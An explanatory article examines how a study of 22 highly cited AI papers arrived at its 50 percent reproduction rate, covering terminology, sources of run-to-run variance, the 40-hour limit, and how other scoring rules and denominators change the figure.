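# Replication rates for highly cited machine-learning papers, and what a 50 percent reproduction figure shows

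## What it means to reproduce a machine-learning paper

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to repeat the experiments of 22 highly cited papers in artificial intelligence. They reproduced 11 at least in part, which is where the 50 percent figure comes from. The figure's meaning depends on what they repeated and what they accepted as the same result.

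Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn tasks from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Most papers in the 50 percent study and in the later cases are empirical. Their authors propose a method, compare it with older ones on a dataset, and report which did best. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley, 2022) calls this a model comparison study and treats it as the standard way to find the best model for a task.

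### The parts of a paper

Suppose that a team publishes a new image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to a category. The team tests it on three data sets against two rivals, an older neural network and a simple linear method, and prints these invented accuracies (the percentage of test images that each method labels correctly):

| Method | Street photographs | Flowers | Satellite images |
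|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier | 92.0 | 84.0 | 95.1 |
| Older network | 90.6 | 81.5 | 94.8 |
| Linear method | 85.3 | 70.2 | 91.7 |

Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, divides an experiment into code, data, outcomes, analysis and conclusion. Suppose researchers compare a new image classifier with two rivals on three data sets. The code includes the classifier and the programs that prepare the images, train the models and score them. The data are the images with their correct labels, one part for training and another held back for testing. Running the code on the data produces outcomes, and the analysis turns these into something that can be compared, such as a table or a statistical test. From the analysis, the researchers conclude that the new classifier beats both rivals on all three data sets.

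For Gundersen, the outcome is the label the program gives each test image, and the accuracies in the table are part of the analysis. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, because a second team usually has only the printed scores to compare with. According to a count in the 2022 review by Gundersen and colleagues, only 4 percent of AI studies share their outcomes in this form. Here, "outcome" therefore means the numbers an experiment produces, including accuracies, and "conclusion" means the statement the authors draw from them. In the 50 percent study, an experiment is one method run on one data set or function, so the invented table holds nine experiments.

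### Four ways to check it

The easiest check is to rerun the original code on the original data. This tests only whether the program produces the published numbers, so it doesn't catch bugs in the program. Gundersen sees little value in a rerun on the same hardware, where the only difference is who runs the code. In *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024) ask the outside team to examine whether the code correctly implements the experiment, and they class a rerun without this check as mere repetition.

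A second team can also ignore the code and write its own from the text of the paper, keeping the data the same. This reimplementation tests whether the description is complete enough to follow and whether the result depends on something peculiar to the original program. Failure is harder to interpret, since the fault may lie with the paper or with the second team. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues had coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps, rebuild the analyses of 48 social-science papers from descriptions of the methods and the original data. Human reviewers had already found all 48 reproducible. With the three best agents, the rebuilt coefficients had the same sign as the published ones more than 85 percent of the time. Kohler and colleagues traced the errors mostly to underspecified methods in the papers, less often to the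 agents.

Researchers disagree about which of these two checks is worth more. Barba (2018) recounts in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* that the statistician David Donoho and colleagues objected to making reimplementation the test, because when two independent programs disagree, nobody can find the reason without comparing both sets of code. Chris Drummond argued in a 2009 machine-learning workshop paper that a repeat has more power the more it differs from the original. The two arguments are compatible, since shared code makes a mismatch easier to explain, and a match is stronger evidence when the second team wrote its program from scratch.

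Neither check shows that the new classifier works on other pictures. That requires testing it on newly collected images, to see whether the finding holds for the task in general or only for the original files. The 2022 review by Gundersen and colleagues cites work by Recht and colleagues in which algorithms generalised poorly even to data sets rebuilt from the same sources.

All nine experiments may hold up even though the new classifier is of no use, because the team left out a better method or tuned its own carefully and the rivals hardly at all. Testing against stronger rivals shows whether the method is an advance. *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (Copetti, De Grandis and Santambrogio, 2026) examines networks that classify the items in a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. On Cora, a graph of this kind, training first without labels raised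 accuracy from 73.2 to 80.1 percent, averaged over eight training methods. Anyone who repeated that comparison should find a gain. But a fixed recipe that mixes each paper's word features with those of its neighbours, twice, and trains no network beforehand, reached 82.0 percent. The average trained network scored below the recipe on all six graphs in the main comparison, though the gap on PubMed was too small to be conclusive. Methods that Copetti and colleagues tuned and picked individually did beat the recipe on some graphs, so the result does not settle whether the approach as a whole is useful.

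### Reproduction and replication

Researchers don't agree on what to call these checks. Barba sorted the literature into authors who use "reproduce" and "replicate" interchangeably and two camps that use them in opposite senses. The larger camp goes back to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who from about 1990 required his doctoral students to leave their work so that a colleague could regenerate every figure with a single command. In this camp, "reproduce" means to get the same results from the same data and code, and "replicate" means to reach the same finding with new data. Barba traces the first outright swap of the two words to Drummond's workshop paper. The Association for Computing Machinery adopted the swapped definitions in 2016 and reversed itself in 2020, partly because computer science was almost alone in using them, according to *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability*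 (2024).

Here, reproduction means repeating a study's experiments on the same data, with the authors' code or a rewritten version, to see whether its results and conclusions hold. Replication means testing a study's finding on newly collected data. Kohler and colleagues make the same distinction. The ACM's current definitions instead depend on whether the second team uses the authors' materials, so a reimplementation that uses none of them would count as replication. The 50 percent study has "A Replication Study" in its subtitle, but it is a reproduction by the definition used here because the team worked with existing data. Comparing a paper's method with stronger competing methods is neither, because it adds experiments that the paper didn't contain.

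### Identical, consistent and failed results

In the 50 percent study, Gundersen and colleagues grade each repeated experiment as identical, consistent or failed. It is identical if the outcome matches the original, and consistent if the outcome differs but the same analysis leads to the same conclusion. Otherwise it has failed.

In the invented paper, a second team that gets 92.0 percent for the new classifier on street photographs has an identical result. If it gets 91.5 for the new classifier and 90.4 for the older network, the result is consistent, because the new classifier still scores higher. If the new classifier gets 90.1 and the older network 90.6, the claimed advantage is gone and the result has failed. Each graded result is a single method's score on a single data set, but the conclusion compares methods, so a judge usually has to look at neighbouring cells of the table before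 grading one. Gundersen also allows a looser degree of success, which the 50 percent study does not use, where a different analysis, such as another measure of accuracy, still supports the original conclusion.

### What the authors share

How hard it is to reproduce a paper depends on which code, data, trained models and settings its authors share. Gundersen distinguishes four levels of sharing.

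- R1 Description: the text of the paper only.
- R2 Code: text and code.
- R3 Data: text and data.
- R4 Experiment: text, code and data.

An R4 paper provides both code and data, so a second team can run the original program. An R3 paper provides only the data, so the team must write the classifier and usually the classifiers it is compared with. An R2 paper provides only the code. Unless the team can find the data elsewhere, it has to gather its own, which makes the work a replication. With an R1 paper, the team has only the description to work from. The 2022 review uses the 1998 paper by LeCun and colleagues on recognising handwritten digits as its example. The digits are public but the code is not, so a repeat is type R3. It succeeds if the rebuilt convolutional network again beats the rebuilt competing classifier by a significant margin, even if the exact error rates differ.

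A result is easier to reproduce with the original program and data, but agreement then supports the finding only for that program and data set. If a new program run on new data agrees with the original, it supports a much broader finding.

### Why an honest rerun gives other numbers

A neural network starts training from random weights and sees its examples in random order. Both depend on the seed, the number that initializes the pseudo-random number generator. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments a hundred times each, changing only the seed. The image network ResNet56 averaged 92.05 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard photograph collection, and its best and worst runs differed by 3.19 points. For the larger ResNet101 on a set of flower pictures, the difference was 9.02 points. These extremes overstate the usual difference between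 runs. The standard deviations, which measure typical spread, were 0.61 and 1.78 points. Even so, a different seed could easily erase a lead of 0.3 points, like the new classifier's on satellite images.

Coakley and Gundersen recount a test by Reimers and Gurevych of two systems for finding names in text, with published scores of 90.94 and 91.21 percent. When Reimers and Gurevych ran both systems with many random seeds, the one with the lower published score did better.

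Fixing the random seed removes only part of the variation. Copetti and colleagues trained some of their networks twice with the same code, settings and seeds, once on a graphics processor (GPU) and once on a laptop with a newer version of the PyTorch library. With the same seed, accuracy differed between the two runs by 0.6 to 1.9 points on average, depending on the network and the data, and by 7.5 points in one case. Accuracy averaged over ten seeds varied less, by at most 1.73 points.

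Rounding is one reason the same code can give different results on different machines. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If you add 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then add 1, the sum rounds up to 1.0078. If you start with 1 and add the two small numbers one at a time, the sum rounds back to 1 each time. Processors that split a long sum among many parallel units may add in different orders. In language models, each word depends on the ones before, so a small difference can affect everything that follows. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* They switched off random sampling and varied the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the number of questions processed together. For one small reasoning model, accuracy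 on a mathematics test varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on that test disappeared.

Bugs in software libraries can also change results. In *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility*, Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen (2023) modified three example programs to be deterministic and ran them on 13 kinds of hardware and in four software environments. The accuracy of two programs varied by more than 6 points. For one of these, part of the cause was a faulty Nvidia component. Nvidia had fixed it in June 2021, but an official software package still included the faulty version a year later. The third program, an easy digit classifier, scored above 99 percent in every setup.

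Authors also leave some settings out of their papers. The 2022 review by Gundersen and colleagues lists 41 design choices that can change a result, including how authors clean the data and how long they search for good settings. In one survey it cites, only 30 percent of AI papers specified which data served as the test set. A team that has to guess may unknowingly run a somewhat different experiment.

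It is therefore hard to get an identical result when retraining a network on another machine. A failed reproduction need not mean that the authors made a mistake or misreported anything, but they may have drawn a firm conclusion from a difference no larger than the noise.

### From single papers to a rate

Chance also affects the share of papers that hold up when someone repeats several of them, because a different sample of papers could have given a different share. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 percent of repeated samples. If 11 of 22 papers hold up, a common formula (the Wilson interval) gives a range of roughly 31 to 69 percent. With 110 of 220, the rate is still 50 percent, but the range narrows to about 43 to 57 percent.

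The formula assumes that the draws are independent and have the same chance of success. It accounts only for random variation in the draws, not for three choices about the rate.

A reproduction rate depends on the scoring rule, which turns results on several experiments or claims into a verdict on the paper. If seven of a paper's nine experiments hold, one fails, and one is unfinished when time runs out, the paper passes under a rule that requires most experiments to hold but fails under one that requires all of them. The rate depends as much on the denominator, the set of papers or experiments over which it is calculated. Gundersen and colleagues selected 30 papers but calculated their rate over the 22 they started. Interpreting the rate also requires a target population, the set of papers it is supposed to describe. Their sample came from the most cited empirical AI papers of 2012, 2014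 and 2016, and they attempted only those with accessible data. A confidence interval does not justify applying the result to machine learning in general, which needs a separate argument.

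## How thirty highly cited AI papers were chosen and tested

Gundersen and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for empirical AI articles from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They ranked each year's results from most to least cited as of January 2018. Some of the results were not empirical studies, so the team skipped those and worked down each ranking until they had ten papers per year.

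When the team wrote up the study, the most cited of these papers had more than 34,000 citations and the least cited had just under 300. The mean was 4,499 and the median 1,666, so a few papers account for much of the total. The 2016 papers had been out for at most two years when the team ranked them by citations, so the ranking favoured work that caught on quickly.

The list covers more than machine learning in the narrow sense. It includes papers on image-recognition networks and two on artificial bee colonies, which are algorithms that imitate foraging bees to find the best value of a mathematical function. Other papers cover faults in rotating machinery and the prediction of where a certain chemical change occurs in proteins. The bee-colony papers have no data set in the usual sense, which is presumably why the study counts a method run on "one data set or function" as an experiment.

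### Sorting the papers by code and data

The team did not try to reproduce eight of the thirty papers. They ruled out work that relied on closed data, because of restricted access, privacy and the labour of collecting new data, and work that needed special hardware. The best-known is the 2016 *Nature* paper by David Silver and colleagues on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a professional player at the board game Go. The main version that ran across many machines used 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs. The others include a machine-learning library for computer clusters, a speech recogniser and a study of Alzheimer's disease. Gundersen and colleagues don't say which obstacle ruled out which paper. By date of publication in print, four of the eight come from 2016 and two from each of the other years, so the most recent papers are the least represented in the results.

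For the rest, the team first looked for a link to the code in the article, then searched Google for the title, then for the title with the word "github", and finally checked the main authors' web pages. They accepted code as original if its documentation tied it to the study or if one of the paper's authors maintained it. They searched for data in much the same way, and assumed they had the right data set if the name matched or if the paper and the download page cited the same article. However, they recorded five mismatches between the data set in the paper and the version online.

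The team classed seven papers as R4, with both code and data available, and 15 as R3, with data only. A paper counted as R4 if its authors had published code for the method in at least one experiment, so the team sometimes had to write the rest. Papers also went into R3 if their authors shared only a compiled program, which other people can run but not read, or if the team would have had to recreate several complicated stages of data preparation or edits made by hand.

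### Forty hours per paper

The team spent at most 40 hours on each paper, not counting breaks, and worked on one experiment at a time. They chose where to start based on how much space each experiment received in the paper and how early it appeared, and usually began with the first eligible one. If they got a result with time left, they moved on to the next. In R4 papers, only experiments covered by the published code were eligible.

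When they had to write code, they used the original programming language and libraries if these were named in the paper and still available. They set the random seeds explicitly, saved every output to file, and ran the experiments on personal computers and a high-end GPU cluster. They did not contact the original authors, reasoning that the documentation should contain all the necessary information. This probably reduced the number of successes, since in earlier work by Edward Raff, which they cite, the success rate rose after contact with authors.

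The team also stopped an attempt early if an experiment needed more computing power than they had, or if they could no longer get any result in the time left, but they still recorded 40 hours. In the slides for a February 2020 talk, *How can we know it is shoulders we stand on?*, Gundersen (2020) lists two more reasons for stopping: data behind a paywall and papers that presented only qualitative results. Fourteen of the 22 papers are listed at 40 hours, and the published table doesn't distinguish attempts that took 40 hours from those the team abandoned sooner.

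The team completed every experiment in only three papers: a bee-colony paper with 46 experiments, a paper with two experiments on finding the most eye-catching parts of an image, and the protein paper, which had one. None of the three came with readable code. For the other 19 papers, the team gave lack of time as a reason for 12, missing code for four and unclear text for three. The percentages in their results table work out at about 119 completed experiments out of 345, and two papers supplied 70 of the completed ones. The verdict on a paper can therefore be based on a small part of it. For example, the team completed one of the ten experiments in a paper by Saad and colleagues on a method of judging image quality.

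### When the attempts took place, and who made them

The article appeared in the proceedings of a 2025 conference, but the experiments were done several years earlier. *Reproducibility in AI research*, which Cappelen and Mølnå wrote as master's students in computer science at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, sets out a plan for them. The plan is undated, but its newest reference is from 2017. The citation ranking is from January 2018, and the GitHub account with the study's code is named AIReproducibility2018. *How Can We Know It Is Shoulders We Stand On?*, an early set of slides by Gundersen, lists the article as forthcoming in 2019 and already gives results. The totals in his February 2020 talk match the published ones except for one more Failure and one fewer Partial Success.

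The attempts therefore most likely took place in 2018, perhaps into 2019. The team worked with the software of that time and could use only the code and data that authors had put online by then.

Cappelen and Mølnå planned for three master's students to do most of the reproduction and analysis, with Gundersen as supervisor and lead writer. Nilsen, the third student, was to choose the papers while the other two designed the procedure. They budgeted 1,680 hours over an autumn project and the master's thesis. The hours recorded for the 22 papers total 708, including the 40-hour entries for attempts that ended early. The students also promised to document every attempt publicly. *Research method in AI*, Nilsen's master's thesis under Gundersen's supervision, describes the task as reproducing results from each paper's account of its method.

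### Four well-known papers

Four of the 22 papers are familiar to most people in machine learning, and other researchers have tested their methods. For all four, the team recorded 40 hours and gave lack of time as the reason for not finishing.

| Paper | Type | Experiments | Completed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | R4 | 4 | 2, both consistent | Success |
| DeCAF | R3 | 4 | 1, failed | Failure |
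| Zeiler and Fergus | R3 | 20 | 0 | No Result |
| Paragraph vectors | R3 | 3 | 0 | No Result |

*XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) describes a program that builds many decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. People use it mainly on tables, such as customer records. The team got consistent results in two experiments and ran out of time for the other two. Later comparisons also favour the method. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, tested it on 45 data sets and found that XGBoost and other tree-based methods beat neural networks on medium-sized tables. They did not check the speeds that Chen and Guestrin reported, which were a large part of the original paper and depend on the computer used.

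Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2014), in *DeCAF*, trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then used its internal activity as a ready-made description of images for a simple classifier to use on other tasks. The replication team completed one of four experiments, and it failed. But Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, later applied the same idea with a different network and reported better results than highly tuned systems on a range of image-classification tasks.

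On Caltech-101, a collection of object pictures, Donahue and colleagues reported 86.9 percent accuracy with 30 training images per category. Zeiler and Fergus, whose paper is in the same sample, reported 86.5 percent with their own network. That makes it unlikely that the 86.9 percent figure is badly wrong, although Zeiler and Fergus didn't repeat the DeCAF experiment. Gundersen and colleagues don't identify the experiment that failed, so the fault may lie with a different data set or with their own version of the method. Their classification of the paper is also puzzling, because its abstract announced the release of an open-source implementation with the network's parameters, which would seem to make the paper R4. The students may not have been able to find the implementation in 2018.

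*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014) projects a network's internal activity back into an image to show which patterns activate each part of the network. Zeiler and Fergus used these pictures to redesign the leading ImageNet network. The replication team completed none of the 20 experiments. The original network took around 12 days to train on one GPU, so a failed first run would have used up a lot of time. Later work gives the redesign some support. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues, 2014) compares a network similar to the redesign with one similar to the older design. The first left the correct label out of its top five guesses for 13.7 percent of images and the second for 16.7 percent, although the two networks also differed in other ways. The pictures are more doubtful as explanations. *A Theoretical Explanation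 for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) argues that the technique partly recovers the input image, and that this has little to do with what the network decides.

The paragraph vector is the case where the reported number did not hold up. *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents* (Le and Mikolov, 2014) represents a text of any length as a vector, a list of numbers that a program learns by predicting the words in the text. It reported about 92.6 percent accuracy in sorting film reviews into positive and negative. In *Ensemble of Generative and Discriminative Techniques for Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews*, Mesnil, Mikolov and colleagues (2014) followed a suggestion from Le on the settings and reached that score, but only when they left the training and test data unshuffled, and they called the result invalid. In unshuffled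 files, reviews with the same label are next to each other. Since the program also learns vectors for the test reviews, their order can reveal their labels.

Mesnil and colleagues got about 89 percent accuracy with paragraph vectors. That is below the 91.2 percent reached by the best earlier method in Le and Mikolov's comparison, so it removes the advantage they claimed on this data set. If Gundersen's team had finished this experiment with shuffled data and got a similar score, they would have had to grade it as failed.

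In *An Empirical Evaluation of doc2vec*, Lau and Baldwin (2016) noted that others had struggled to reproduce the original paragraph vector results, but found that the method performed robustly when first trained on a large outside collection of text. They tested it on finding duplicate forum questions and judging how similar two sentences are.

The study gave the same verdict, "No Result", to a network design that others rebuilt with good results and to a sentiment score that one of its own authors later helped to reject.

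### What the 40-hour limit measures

Gundersen and colleagues chose a limit of 40 hours partly for practical reasons and partly because they considered it a reasonable effort. They predicted that a well-documented study should be reproducible in that time. The limit fits the plan by Cappelen and Mølnå, who had set out to test whether authors document AI results well enough for others to reproduce them "with reasonable effort". Such a test needs a time limit because a skilled team with unlimited time could fill most gaps in a description by trial and error.

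A later experiment with one of the 22 papers gives this argument some support. Gundersen's team had spent 33 hours on a paper by Rodriguez and Laio about clustering, the sorting of unlabelled data into groups. In *AI Copilots for Reproducibility in Science*, Bibal, Minton and colleagues (2025) used an AI system to list what was missing from the paper and its materials. Project members, standing in for the original authors, then supplied the data files, settings, code and instructions. Two people who had never seen the paper, one with a doctorate in data science and the other a college student, each reproduced the experiments in about an hour. Their difference in training hardly mattered when the materials were complete, which suggests that Gundersen's team spent most of the 33 hours working around gaps in the documentation.

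It is a single paper, though, and Bibal and colleagues chose it because Gundersen's team had already reproduced it. The one hour also excludes the time project members spent preparing the materials. The two users only had to regenerate figures and tables from the same code and data, which is much easier than implementing a method from its description.

The main objection to the 40-hour limit is that a specialist can achieve far more in that time than a newcomer. The three students worked on papers on subjects as different as speech-free sensor data, bee colonies and protein chemistry, and Gundersen and colleagues accept that they knew less about these subjects than a specialist would. The team stopped well before 40 hours on two papers because they couldn't work out what to do, and they concede that either the articles left out details or they didn't know enough to follow them.

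This is hard to correct for afterwards. In *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen (2026) scored 918 papers on the effort needed to reproduce them, and tried to include the expertise required. When a second reader scored 46 of the papers, the two expertise scores differed by an average of about two points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than one point each for code, data, settings and procedure. Snelleman et al. left expertise out of the analysis because the scores were too unreliable.

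Snelleman and colleagues also applied their scoring to the 22 papers. Attempts to reproduce papers with poorly documented code or settings were less likely to succeed within 40 hours, with correlations of −0.37 and −0.32. The results therefore reflect documentation to some extent, but the testers' skill and other causes could also explain much of the variation. With 22 papers, the estimates are also imprecise.

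The 40-hour limit is also harder on papers with many experiments, since a paper with 68 got the same time as a paper with one. Training time matters too, because the team gave up on attempts that could not produce a result before the deadline. The team recorded a lack of hardware or software as a problem in only one paper, but a long training run can use up the available time even on adequate hardware.

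Forty hours is a fair amount of time to test what a competent outsider can do with a paper in a working week, but Gundersen and colleagues say it was clearly too short to reproduce all the experiments. For three papers, including those by Zeiler and Fergus and by Le and Mikolov, the team ran out of time before completing any experiment, so the study provides no evidence on whether those papers' results were right.

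## How the 50 percent was scored, and what other rules give

The papers by Zeiler and Fergus and by Le and Mikolov both count as "not reproduced" in the 50 percent figure, although the team completed none of their experiments. This follows from the way Gundersen and colleagues turned the grades for single experiments into one verdict per paper:

- Success: every completed experiment is identical or consistent.
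- Partial Success: some completed experiments are identical or consistent and others failed.
- Failure: every completed experiment failed.
- No Result: the team completed no experiment.

Of the 22 papers that Gundersen and colleagues started to reproduce, six were Successes, five were Partial Successes, six were Failures and five gave No Result. The 50 percent figure combines the first two groups (11 of 22), which the team calls "Inclusive Success". It calls the other two groups together "Inclusive Failure". The team combined the groups because it wanted larger ones in such a small sample. The Failures (27 percent) are papers for which the team got results that went against the original conclusions. For the No Result papers (23 percent), the team had nothing to compare.

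These definitions specify "completed" experiments, but the article leaves that word out. It defines a Success as a study in which "all of the experiments" hold, which could also mean all the experiments in the original paper. According to a later passage, a study with only one matching experiment is a Partial Success even if the paper has many. Read literally, this would include the image-quality paper by Saad and colleagues, where the team completed one of ten experiments and it matched, but the printed verdict for that paper is Success.

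The published results show that the rule was applied only to completed experiments. For each paper, the results table gives the number of experiments and the percentages that the team completed and graded as identical, consistent or failed. No paper has more than 68 experiments, so each rounded percentage fits only one whole number. For example, 12 percent of 68 must be eight. Converting the percentages to counts and applying the rule to completed experiments alone gives the printed verdict for all 22 papers.

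### Two versions of the results table

That is true of the version in the conference proceedings. In a preprint from December 2024, Gundersen and colleagues report the same percentages but label five papers differently. All five are Successes in the proceedings. In the preprint, four of them, including XGBoost and the paper by Saad and colleagues, are Partial Successes, and the fifth, a 2014 paper by Chen and colleagues on classifying remote-sensing images, is a Failure. Gundersen's team completed six of the experiments in the Chen paper and none failed, so the preprint's label can't be right under the stated rule.

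The preprint's table lists one Success, nine Partial Successes, seven Failures and five No Results, so 10 of 22 (45 percent) succeeded at least partly. Its text already gives the totals for those categories as 6, 5, 6 and 5, or 11 of 22 (50 percent). The proceedings version is the one to use because its table, text and rule agree.

The old labels are probably left over from a stricter rule. The preprint's only Success is the clustering paper by Rodriguez and Laio, which is also the only paper where every completed experiment gave an identical outcome. Early slides by Gundersen fit this explanation. They list 3 percent Success and 30 percent Partial Success, which is one and nine of the 30 papers. (The percentages on that slide add up to 113, so its other figures aren't reliable.) Gundersen's results slide from February 2020 has six Successes and four Partial Successes, so the number of papers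 that counted as reproduced was still ten, and the eleventh came later.

Whether the count is ten or eleven makes little difference to the headline figure. The number of full Successes can change more, because it depends on whether a Success needs the same numbers or only the same conclusion. In *The Replication Assessment Problem in Software Engineering*, Destefanis, Shepperd and Yousefi (2026) recommend that researchers state such criteria before they look at the results, so that nobody can choose a threshold to suit them. They reviewed ten studies from 2021 to 2025 that repeated earlier software-engineering research. Five reached a partial or mixed verdict, the most common outcome, and in four of the ten a reader could not tell for certain what the verdict was based on. Gundersen and colleagues do better than those four, since anyone can apply their rule to their table. But if they did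 relax the definition of Success after the attempts were over, they already knew what result each definition would give.

### One match is enough

The 11 papers behind the 50 percent figure had very different results. In the table, "held up" means identical or consistent.

| Paper | Experiments | Completed | Held up | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia et al., protein chemistry | 1 | 1 | 1 | Success |
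| Rodriguez and Laio, clustering | 7 | 6 | 6 | Success |
| Chen et al. 2014, remote sensing | 16 | 6 | 6 | Success |
| Alexe et al., finding objects in images | 18 | 4 | 4 | Success |
| Chen and Guestrin, XGBoost | 4 | 2 | 2 | Success |
| Saad et al., image quality | 10 | 1 | 1 | Success |
| Li, Niu and Xiao, bee colonies | 46 | 46 | 34 | Partial Success |
| Li and Yao, particle swarms | 21 | 7 | 4 | Partial Success |
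| Chen et al. 2016, adaptive filters | 4 | 2 | 1 | Partial Success |
| Ordóñez and Roggen, wearable sensors | 4 | 2 | 1 | Partial Success |
| Akay and Karaboga, bee colonies | 68 | 8 | 1 | Partial Success |

The team completed all 46 experiments in the paper by Li, Niu and Xiao, and 34 held up. The paper by Akay and Karaboga got the same verdict, but only one of its 68 experiments held up, seven failed and the team never completed the other 60. The paper by Saad and colleagues got a better verdict than either, though the team knows far less about it than about the paper by Li, Niu and Xiao. All three papers count equally toward the 50 percent.

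Three of the six Failures, including DeCAF, also rest on little evidence, because the team completed only one experiment for each. Of the 17 papers that gave any result, nine have verdicts based on one or two experiments. A paper with only one completed experiment can't be a Partial Success, because that verdict requires mixed results across experiments.

The verdict therefore depends partly on how many experiments the team completed. If each experiment in a paper has an independent 20 percent chance of holding up, the paper has a 20 percent chance of counting as reproduced after one experiment. After eight, the chance that at least one holds up is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83 percent. Full Success becomes less likely with more experiments, because all of them must hold up. If each has a 90 percent chance, the paper's chance of Success falls from 90 percent after one experiment to 43 percent after eight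 (0.9⁸). Real experiments from the same paper are not independent, so the actual effect is weaker but in the same direction. With more time, the team could only have added to the 11 reproduced papers, because a paper with one match stays on the list whatever later experiments show. Any of the Successes except the protein paper could still have dropped to a Partial Success.

### The case for counting partial successes

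Gundersen and colleagues defend their treatment of partial successes by pointing out that outsiders can't fully control differences in hardware and software, so the original researchers might get their results every time while a second team doesn't. They argue that a Partial Success is evidence that the experiments are "documented so well that third parties are able to repeat them".

This works well for Li, Niu and Xiao. The team had no readable code for that paper and wrote their own, so they could hardly have matched 34 of 46 experiments without a usable description. Counting such a paper as a Failure because of the other 12 would be harsh. Strict rules are especially likely to fail papers with many experiments. If each of 46 experiments had a 98 percent chance of holding up, again independently, all 46 would hold up only about 39 percent of the time.

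For Akay and Karaboga, the argument is weak. Even a faulty bee-colony algorithm may find the best value of an easy test function, which could explain the one match in eight. Differences in hardware and software don't explain the seven failures very well either, because the "consistent" grade already allows for different numbers. Small variations can reverse a close comparison between two methods, but many of the comparisons would have to be close to produce seven failures out of eight.

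The argument would also imply that some of the Failures were well documented, since it treats completing an experiment as evidence that the documentation was good enough. For a 2012 paper by Peng and colleagues, who had shared their code and data, the team completed 24 of 31 experiments in ten hours. All 24 failed, so outsiders could evidently run the experiments but couldn't reach the same conclusions. A single match shows that one conclusion survived, but it is little evidence about the rest of the paper. Most people who read that half of a set of papers "was reproduced" will think this describes the results rather than the documentation.

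Psychologists have used nearly the opposite rule. Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues (2021), in *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges*, reran analyses from 25 *Psychological Science* articles on the original data. They checked 789 numbers, drawn from a few paragraphs of results in each article. An article failed if even one number was off by 10 percent or more, if a result changed between statistically significant and not significant, or if there was too little information to finish the check. Nine articles (36 percent) passed without help from their authors, and the total rose to 15 (60 percent) after authors answered questions. Only 37 of the 789 numbers (about 5 percent) were still off by 10 percent or more, and as far as Hardwicke and colleagues could tell, none of the mismatches affected an article's conclusions.

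An earlier study led by Hardwicke, *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility*, found the same pattern in the journal *Cognition*. In 13 of 35 articles, at least one number could not be reproduced even with the authors' help, but only 64 of 1,324 numbers were affected. Because one such number is enough to fail an article, a few spread over many articles produce a high failure rate. The rule behind the 50 percent figure would instead produce a high success rate from a few matches spread over many papers.

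### Eleven papers under other rules

Only the first rate in this table comes from the study. The others are new calculations from the results table in the proceedings.

| What counts as reproduced | Out of | Working | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one completed experiment held up | Papers started | 11/22 | 50% |
| At least half of the completed experiments held up | Papers started | 10/22 | 45% |
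| More than half held up | Papers started | 8/22 | 36% |
| More than 75 percent held up | Papers started | 6/22 | 27% |
| All completed experiments held up (Success) | Papers started | 6/22 | 27% |
| The team completed every experiment in the paper, and all held up | Papers started | 1/22 | 5% |
| At least one completed experiment held up | Papers that gave a result | 11/17 | 65% |
| At least one completed experiment held up | Papers sampled | 11/30 | 37% |

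Raff (2019) applied the 75 percent threshold to the claims in a paper in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*. Gundersen and colleagues describe it as stricter than Partial Success and less strict than Success. That is true in principle, but among these 22 papers only the six Successes meet it. The paper by Li, Niu and Xiao just misses it, with 34 matches out of 46, or 74 percent. One more match would have taken it to 76 percent and raised the rate to 7 of 22. Raff might also have scored the papers differently, since a single claim such as "our method beats its rivals" can summarise a dozen experiments.

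The 5 percent comes from the protein paper, which had only one experiment to reproduce. In the other two papers the team finished, at least some experiments failed. The figure mainly measures how rarely the team finished a paper, so it doesn't show that 95 percent of the papers contain results that don't hold.

The last two rows keep the lenient rule and change the denominator. The rate is 65 percent among the 17 papers that gave a result, which comes closest to measuring whether a finding holds up once somebody has managed to repeat part of the work. It is 37 percent among all 30 papers, which measures how often an outsider who starts from the citation ranking gets any result to match within the 40-hour limit. The published 50 percent falls between these rates because Gundersen and colleagues left out the eight papers they couldn't attempt but kept those where they ran out of time or couldn't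 follow the text.

This makes some sense, because unclear text is a fault in a paper's documentation, which the study set out to test. Unclear text was the reason for two of the five No Results. The other three were due to lack of time, which may have had as much to do with long training runs or the team's experience as with the documentation. Leaving out only those three gives 11 of 19, or 58 percent.

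A stricter rule can also be combined with a different denominator. Six Successes are 35 percent of the papers that gave a result and 20 percent of the papers sampled. Someone could quote 65 percent from this study to make the field look good or 20 percent to make it look bad, and either figure would be arithmetically correct.

### Counting experiments instead of papers

Another option is to count experiments instead of giving each paper a verdict. Of the roughly 119 experiments the team completed, 27 gave identical results, 34 gave consistent results and 58 failed, so 61 (51 percent) were reproduced. Those 61 are 18 percent of all 345 experiments in the papers.

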